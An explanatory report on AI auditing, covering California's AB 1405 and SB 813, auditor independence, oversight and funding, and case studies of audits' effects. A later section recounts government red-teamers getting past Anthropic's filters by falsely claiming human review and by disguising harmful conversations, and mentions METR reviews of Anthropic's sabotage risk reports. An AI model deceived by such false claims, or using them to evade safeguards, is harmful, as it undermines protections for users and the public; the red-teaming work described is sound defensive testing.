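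The bill's independence rules changed a great deal before it passed. The earlier rules below come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

| | Version of April 2025 | Law enacted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the auditee | Not within 12 months after the audit | Not while working on the audit |
| Auditing a former employer | Not within 12 months of working there | Not within 12 months of a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit |
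| Financial ties | None except the audit fee | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence; reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself |
| Starting date | January 2027 | January 2029 |

Under the 2025 version, an auditor who finished a report on a developer in March would have had to wait until the following March to accept a job there. Under the enacted law, the auditor can apply the day after the audit ends and start work in April. The law forbids auditors to seek or negotiate a job during the audit, but an auditor who knows that the developer often hires its auditors still has a reason to write a favourable report.

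The legislature had earlier been moving towards tighter rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* describes amendments to "further restrict the revolving door". One possible argument for the later loosening is that few people have the right skills, and a year-long ban might deter some of them from auditing.

The enacted law's ban on job negotiations is clearer about whom it covers, because it applies to any individual who conducts the audit. The 2025 ban applied to an "enrolled AI auditor", which could be a company, so an audit firm might have argued that its individual employees weren't covered. The enacted law also bars auditors from evaluating a system or control that they played a material part in designing, building or running. It has no general ban on auditors selling other services to the auditee, although a very large consulting contract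 might count as a tie that impairs independence.

### Sanctions and the exemption for accountants

Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give them written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own, but removal would end an auditor's right to sell covered audits in California. Losing that right could ruin a firm that does nothing else but might have little effect on a large consulting company.

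The bigger difficulty is finding out about misconduct. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the auditee, but not to the public or the state. The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's access and list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess. An outsider who never sees the report can't complain that it is misleading, so complaints will probably come mostly from people inside the two companies. The law protects the auditor's employees against retaliation if they report a violation to the authorities. It also requires auditors to keep their evidence for at least ten years, which would help an investigator who learned of a problem late.

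Licensed accountants have to register too, but the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, including the code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It makes a similar exception to the rules on what a report must contain. If the agency decides that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates.

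The exemption saves accountants from following two sets of rules, and the accounting profession has much more experience of disciplining its members than the new registry will have. But professional standards didn't stop PwC from giving Facebook clean privacy reports for years. The exemption also seems to free accountants from any stricter independence rules the agency adopts later. If the agency brought back the 12-month ban on taking a job with the auditee, the ban would apply to specialist AI firms but apparently not to accounting firms.

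The registry may also be expensive. The agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law lets the agency charge registration fees up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors registered and had to cover $5 million, each would owe $100,000 a year. Small firms might decide not to register, or the state would have to cover part of the cost.

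### SB 813 and the abandoned liability shield

The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The original bill would also have let private organisations certify AI products, and would have protected certified products from lawsuits over injury and property damage, except for claims of intentional misconduct.

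The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but deploys them anyway. Under the bill, if a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held either the company or the AI developer liable. The committee also warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers would lower their standards to compete for customers. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified.

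This shield would have strengthened the incentive to find a lenient auditor. If a company expected to pay $20 million a year in injury claims, a certificate that blocked nearly all of them would have been worth almost $20 million a year. A certifier that refused to issue one would have lost a customer who could pay a large fee. The shield would also have made lax certificates harder to expose, because lawsuits are one of the main ways injured people obtain a company's internal documents.

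In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which an injured person could have rebutted with evidence. The enacted law has no such presumption. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the court a good audit, but the injured person can still show what the auditor missed. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the shield, said courts could already do.

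The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether an IVO is free from the assessed company's control. The company may still pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes in its funding.

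The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney calls California's SB 813 a voluntary framework, and the bill doesn't require any company to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). StateScoop nevertheless refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

California lawmakers have repeatedly backed away from making AI audits compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists four bills whose earlier versions required independent audits, including SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers. As of July 2026, none had become law with that requirement. The committee attributes this to unresolved questions about who could do the audits, which standards auditors should apply and how to hold them accountable. Business groups made the same complaint in a letter opposing AB 1405, although that bill would have addressed part of it.

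### Licences and accreditation

Unlike a registry, which lists auditors, a licensing authority can turn away those that aren't good enough. Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, requires a state commission on technology to study licensing for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and recommend legislation, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. The summary in LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) describes a complete framework for IVOs, which suggests that the original bill went further than the version enacted.

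The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says that the discussion draft of the federal Great American AI Act would also introduce licences. A federal centre would license IVOs, receive their audit results and discipline those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year. Sending the results to the centre would close a gap in California's law, because the authority that oversees the auditors would see their findings.

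Accreditation is a formal check of an auditor's competence and procedures, often by a private body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors need to know, to a general standard that bars certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems. An accredited certifier therefore shouldn't be auditing its own advice, but the company being audited still chooses and pays the certifier.

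Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification for frontier AI auditors, covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. People without the basic qualification could still do limited technical work. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends that professional bodies keep public registers of members, organise peer review and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases.

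Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors and gives the others a status they could lose. But it does little to stop a competent auditor from softening a report unless somebody checks the work afterwards.

### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of publicly traded companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal. It examines samples of auditors' work and can fine firms or ban them from auditing these companies.

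Research suggests that these inspections improved audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that had clients listed in the United States. Some of these auditors were open to inspection, while others were in countries that did not let American inspectors in. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole gap.

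*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) relies on the new system having reached different companies at different times. After it reached a company, investors reacted more strongly to the company's earnings news, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. This is less direct evidence about the audits, since investors might have been reassured simply by the existence of inspectors.

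Inspection also seems to have driven out weak firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms, and that they tended to be of lower quality than those that stayed. When their clients moved to new auditors, those auditors were more likely to warn that the client might not survive. Losing weak AI auditors in the same way might improve audits of hiring tools, which many firms could do. But if even a few frontier auditors left, developers could have almost nobody to hire.

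Brundage and colleagues want a body like the PCAOB for frontier AI. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, or give several auditors the same evidence and see whether they reach similar conclusions. Like backchecks, these methods would work best where the criteria are precise. Repeating an audit also means showing a developer's secrets to more people.

The inspectors could come under the influence of AI companies, auditors or a government. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues recommend varied funding and a board with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove board members. That would make it harder for one government to protect its own companies, but disagreements between governments could leave seats empty or delay new standards.

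### Who else could choose and pay the auditor

The most direct way to stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor is to let someone else choose. In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment was one of several changes that together made pollution auditors more truthful. Random assignment would be harder to use for frontier AI. Suppose six firms can audit a developer, but two sell it consulting, one employs several people who have just left the developer, and another has no staff available. That leaves two firms to draw from, and one of them may lack an expert on biological weapons.

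Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the auditee pay, and mixtures of them. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The likely weaknesses in the table follow from each payer's incentives.

| Who pays the auditor | Advantage | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if the auditor understates a risk they cover | They have little reason to pay for checks on harms they don't cover |
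| A fund run by a regulator | The developer can't withhold payment | Politicians may cut the budget or favour certain companies |
| Business customers in high-stakes fields | They suffer directly if the system fails | Each can wait for another customer to pay |
| A levy on the industry | No developer pays its own auditor | Developers may gain control of the body that spends the money |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) work out a version of the levy in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. That comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

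The plan would break the direct financial link between a developer and its assessor. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should convene the founding members and provide the first money. If contributions stay voluntary, a company that gets a harsh report can stop paying, or threaten to. Several companies acting together could pressure the whole fund, which none of them could do to an auditor with many separate clients. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, though the companies could still lobby over who sits on the fund's board.

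In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Brundage and colleagues had called for progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits. The laws that Illinois and California passed that year still let them pay.

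A shortage of experts would probably be a bigger obstacle than money. If six companies each paid $10 million a year, the $60 million would fund 100 AAL-1 audits even at the upper estimate of $600,000 each, but there aren't enough experts to carry out that many. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who often have the technical skills and could use the extra income. A well-funded levy could also pay enough to attract engineers from the developers. They would know where to look for problems, but many would own shares in their former employer and have friends on the teams they had to audit.

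## Whether audits change what companies do

*AI auditing* reviewed 341 academic studies published between 2018 and 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. It found that some audits led to results such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule, but that such effects were "fairly uncommon".

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that an audit changed what a company does is a change in its system that someone outside the company can measure. A new ethics committee or a promise is weaker evidence. For example, recruitment companies accepted recommendations from the UK's Information Commissioner, but their acceptance proves little until someone retests their tools.

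An improvement after an audit doesn't show that the audit caused it, because the company might have improved anyway. Suppose the gap between men's and women's scores in a program that scores résumés falls from eight points to three in the year after an audit. If the gap in similar unaudited programs fell from eight points to four, the audit may account for only one of the five points. The best comparison comes from randomly choosing which companies to audit, or how to audit them, as researchers did with polluting factories in Gujarat.

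The change should also last after attention fades. A company could fix a fault in time for a retest and bring it back with the next update. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), most audits are still one-off, even though many systems change often or without notice. The study repeatedly tested OpenAI's and DeepSeek's content moderation during summer 2025 and found changes that the companies had not announced.

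### Gender Shades

Gender Shades, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose program is called Face++, sold these programs to software developers. Buolamwini and Gebru used them as any customer could, on photographs of members of parliament. About half of the members had darker skin, and a little under half were women.

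All three programs did worst on women with darker skin, getting between 20.8% and 34.7% of them wrong, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men with lighter skin, and IBM's got 0.3% of them wrong.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, much as security researchers warn a company about a flaw before publishing it. The New York Times published the names in February 2018. Because the audit named three competitors at once, each had reason to worry that another would fix its program first.

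*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each program's error rates for the group it handled worst and the group it handled best.

| Company | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
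|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM (named) | 34.4 | 16.7 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 6.6% |

IBM released a new version about two months after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for women with darker skin, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer.

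### Did the audit cause the improvement?

Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so the choice was not random. They had no 2017 figures for either company. If Kairos had started with a gap of 40 points, it would have improved about as much as IBM without being on the original list. Kairos already knew about the audit and may have improved partly because of it, which would make the effect of naming a company look smaller than it was.

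Even so, the Gender Shades audit is the most likely explanation for much of the change. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and all three companies it named made large improvements within months. The far larger gains for women with darker skin than for men with lighter skin are weaker evidence, because the programs already made almost no mistakes on those men.

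In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) then checked whether the improvement extended to other tasks. In October 2019 they tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
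|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Guessing age to within eight years | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |

By this time Raji and Buolamwini had publicly named Amazon too, and its gender gap had fallen to half a percentage point. The celebrity photographs may have been easier to classify than the politicians' photographs, so the 2018 and 2019 figures aren't strictly comparable. But Clarifai's gap of 19.1 points suggests that they weren't easy for every program. For a second time, the companies that researchers had publicly tested did much better on gender than one they hadn't.

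Microsoft's gap also stayed small more than a year after its update, and on new photographs. The new photographs matter because a company could improve its score by training its program on the original test. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) warns that this may have happened with the Gender Shades photographs, so later tests that reuse them are weak evidence.

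Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of nearly 30 points on age, which suggests that they fixed mainly what auditors had measured. However, nobody had measured their age gaps before, so the companies may have reduced these too. Age is also harder to guess than gender. Clarifai's smaller gap doesn't show that its product is better, since its program got the age wrong for 45% of all the photographs.

An audit of gender guessing can also miss more serious uses of the technology. Police use face recognition to identify suspects, and a false match can lead to an innocent person's arrest. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

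In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to the police until Congress regulated it. Campaigners had cited Gender Shades for two years by then, but the companies acted during nationwide protests over racism and policing, which were probably the immediate cause.

### Meta's housing advertisements

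In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in how it showed housing advertisements. A landlord may ask Facebook to show an ad to everyone in a city, but Facebook's algorithms determine who sees it. The department alleged that the algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex.

Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the Justice Department's Fair Housing Act case. It paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act, according to the department's page on the case. That sum was trivial for Meta. More importantly, the settlement required the company to build a "Variance Reduction System", meet numerical targets and let an outside reviewer check the results.

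The settlement compares the people who could have seen an ad with those who did:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

The eligible share is a group's share of the audience that the advertiser chose, weighted by how many ads those people had recently seen. The actual share is the group's share of the views that the ad received. Suppose an apartment ad has these shares:

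| Group | Eligible share | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 72% | 12 |
| Black | 15% | 9% | 6 |
| Hispanic | 15% | 11% | 4 |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 |

The differences add up to 24, so the variance is 12%, which means 12% of the views would have to go to people in other groups for the shares to match. Meta's system tries to reduce this figure while the ad is running. Ads on Facebook compete in automatic auctions, and the system raises or lowers the landlord's bid to reach more people from groups that have seen too little of the ad.

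Meta didn't have to bring every ad under the limit. The targets set the percentage of housing ads that had to be within a variance of 10%, and a smaller percentage that had to be within 5%. They rose in stages during 2023. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 views, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023):

| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Meta's result, April 2023 | Target from December 2023 |
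|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta welcomed the finding that it had met the targets and said it planned to extend the system beyond housing.

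### What Guidehouse could verify

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, and the Justice Department accepted the choice. For its first report, Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got exactly the same percentages. That rules out errors in Meta's final arithmetic, but it can't show whether the totals were right, because Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no ads of its own.

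Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data. Facebook doesn't ask users their race, so Meta estimates it from their surname and postcode, and assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability is above 50%. When Guidehouse used the same cutoff in its own calculation, 96.0% of the artificial ads were within the 10% limit. When it raised the cutoff to 60%, 59.5% were.

Guidehouse accepted 50% because it is common practice and Meta had already agreed on that figure with the Justice Department. But the choice of figure changed the results on artificial data by much more than the margin by which Meta met its real targets. Guidehouse could verify the percentages without establishing how fairly Meta showed the ads to people of different races.

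### Testing Meta's system from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran test ads, which Guidehouse had not done. They paid for 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned on Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. The ads were for things such as golf, hair products and university courses, because Meta might have rejected real housing ads without the label.

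The system did what the settlement required. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was usually below 5% even without the system.

However, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and reaching each person cost 12.0% more. The researchers included an ad for a hair product because they expected Facebook to favour Black women when showing it with the system off. In four of six tests with this ad, both groups being compared saw it less when the system was on. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down", because the system narrowed the gap without giving either group more opportunities.

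Meta could probably have avoided this cost. When Imana and colleagues split the same $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they reached more people in each group in the vast majority of tests.

The researchers also found weaknesses in the targets. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times gets a perfect score for sex, because the formula counts views instead of people. The targets also give small and large ads equal weight. Meta is allowed to leave 19% of ads with more than 1,000 views above the 10% limit for race. Judging by the sizes of political ads, the largest 19% could account for 79% of all views. The researchers don't claim that Meta has used this loophole.

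The researchers' most useful comparison concerns job and credit ads, to which Meta extended the system voluntarily, with no legal target. They ran the hair-product ad with each label and measured the share of its views that went to Black users. They estimated that this share would have been 42% for a perfectly balanced ad.

| Label on the ad | Views by Black users | Approximate variance |
|---|---|---|
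| None, system off | 60–65% | 18–23% |
| Job or credit, no legal target | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| Housing, legal target | 43–44% | 1–2% |

This is good evidence that the target mattered, because the company and the ad were the same and Meta said it used the same system. But it rests on one ad shown to three audiences, so the difference could be larger or smaller for other ads.

Court oversight of Meta was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. Repeating these tests now would show whether the improvement in housing ads lasted without that oversight.

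### Faults that frontier developers fixed

Government testers have found flaws in frontier models that developers then fixed. In 2025 OpenAI closed the two security holes that CAISI, the US testing centre, had found in ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse led OpenAI to change its products, enforce its rules better, and give extra training to the programs that detect dangerous requests.

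The British testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Developing a method that got past all of them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

Both governments also tested Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic fixed that flaw. After another attack disguised harmful conversations so that the filters didn't recognise them, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to resist attacks of that type. This is a better response than blocking only the example the testers had found.

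The cause of these repairs is clearer than the cause of IBM's improvement, because the developers couldn't fix these flaws until someone found them, and outsiders did. The developers might have found them later, perhaps after an attack. But most of the details come from the companies. NIST, which runs CAISI, endorses their accounts and refers readers to them. Neither company published success rates for the attacks before and after its repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the products became.

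### Risk reports that Anthropic revised

Outside reviewers have also led Anthropic to rewrite its reports on how its models might cause a catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on sabotage, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review.

METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR said the reasoning in the March version was still weak in several places.

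METR also expected Anthropic to change its February 2026 report on automated AI research, and took the expected changes into account in a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR maintained that the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it, which might also be dangerous.

A better report gives the board and the public a more accurate picture of the risk, but it doesn't by itself make the model safer. METR's reviews show that Anthropic changed what it wrote, but not that it added a safeguard or delayed a release in response.

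### Releases that developers delayed

In June 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch of its GPT-5.6 models while US officials reviewed possible cybersecurity risks. The White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives, and OpenAI scheduled it for July 9, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

This is the clearest case of an outside review delaying a frontier model, but the public account leaves out what the tests found and whether OpenAI changed anything. The reviewer was the US government, which had forced Anthropic to cut off access to two models that same month. A developer might not wait several weeks for METR, which can only publish its opinion.

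Developers also delay models for their own reasons, so a delay does not by itself show that an outside audit had an effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026 because internal tests could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's own safety framework required the slowdown.

### Findings that companies overrode

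There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a frontier developer released a model after an outside tester advised against it. The closest example is METR's remaining objections to Anthropic's reports, which concern the quality of an argument rather than a decision to release.

One possible reason is that developers heed serious warnings. Another is that evaluators usually describe what a model can do without recommending whether to release it, so the developer has no recommendation to override. Confidentiality may also hide cases. For example, OpenAI could have blocked some of the conclusions in METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

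Online platforms provide clearer examples, because EU law makes them publish their audits and say which recommendations they reject. These disclosures show that X rejected some of FTI's recommendations and that Pornhub declined to introduce age checks across its site.

### What gave companies a reason to act

The cases differ in what the company stood to lose by ignoring the audit.

| What accompanied the audit | Case | What changed | Main doubt |
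|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Gender Shades | The gap in guessing gender shrank at all three named companies | Other tasks may not have improved |
| Publicity | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Anthropic revised its risk reports | Its safeguards may have stayed the same |
| A legal target | Meta's housing ads | Variance by race fell below 10% in every test | The ads reached fewer people |
| A sales incentive | Flaws at OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies repaired them | Most details come from the companies |
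| Government pressure | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI postponed the launch by a few weeks | The model itself may not have changed |
| Nothing binding | Meta's job and credit ads | Little | Researchers tested only one ad |

Some cases belong in more than one row. IBM and Microsoft sold their face-analysis programs to other businesses, so they could also lose customers through bad publicity. A flaw that lets criminals take over a customer's session is bad for sales even if the public never hears of it. The maker of a biased hiring tool has less reason to fix it, because the employer who pays for the tool may not notice the harm and the rejected applicants aren't the maker's customers.

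Publicity works only while people are paying attention, and a company that nobody has heard of may have little to fear from it. A legal target can keep up the pressure for years, but its effect depends heavily on what the target requires. Meta's engineers had to reduce variance but did not have to maintain the number of people who saw each ad. New York City's hiring law also requires audits to report a number, but sets no minimum for it.

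These cases probably make audits look more effective than they are, because companies like to announce repairs and have no reason to announce that they ignored a finding. A regulator could measure the effect of audits more fairly by listing 100 hiring tools, choosing 50 at random to audit this year, and testing all 100 a year later. It could then audit the other 50, so that no company would escape an audit.
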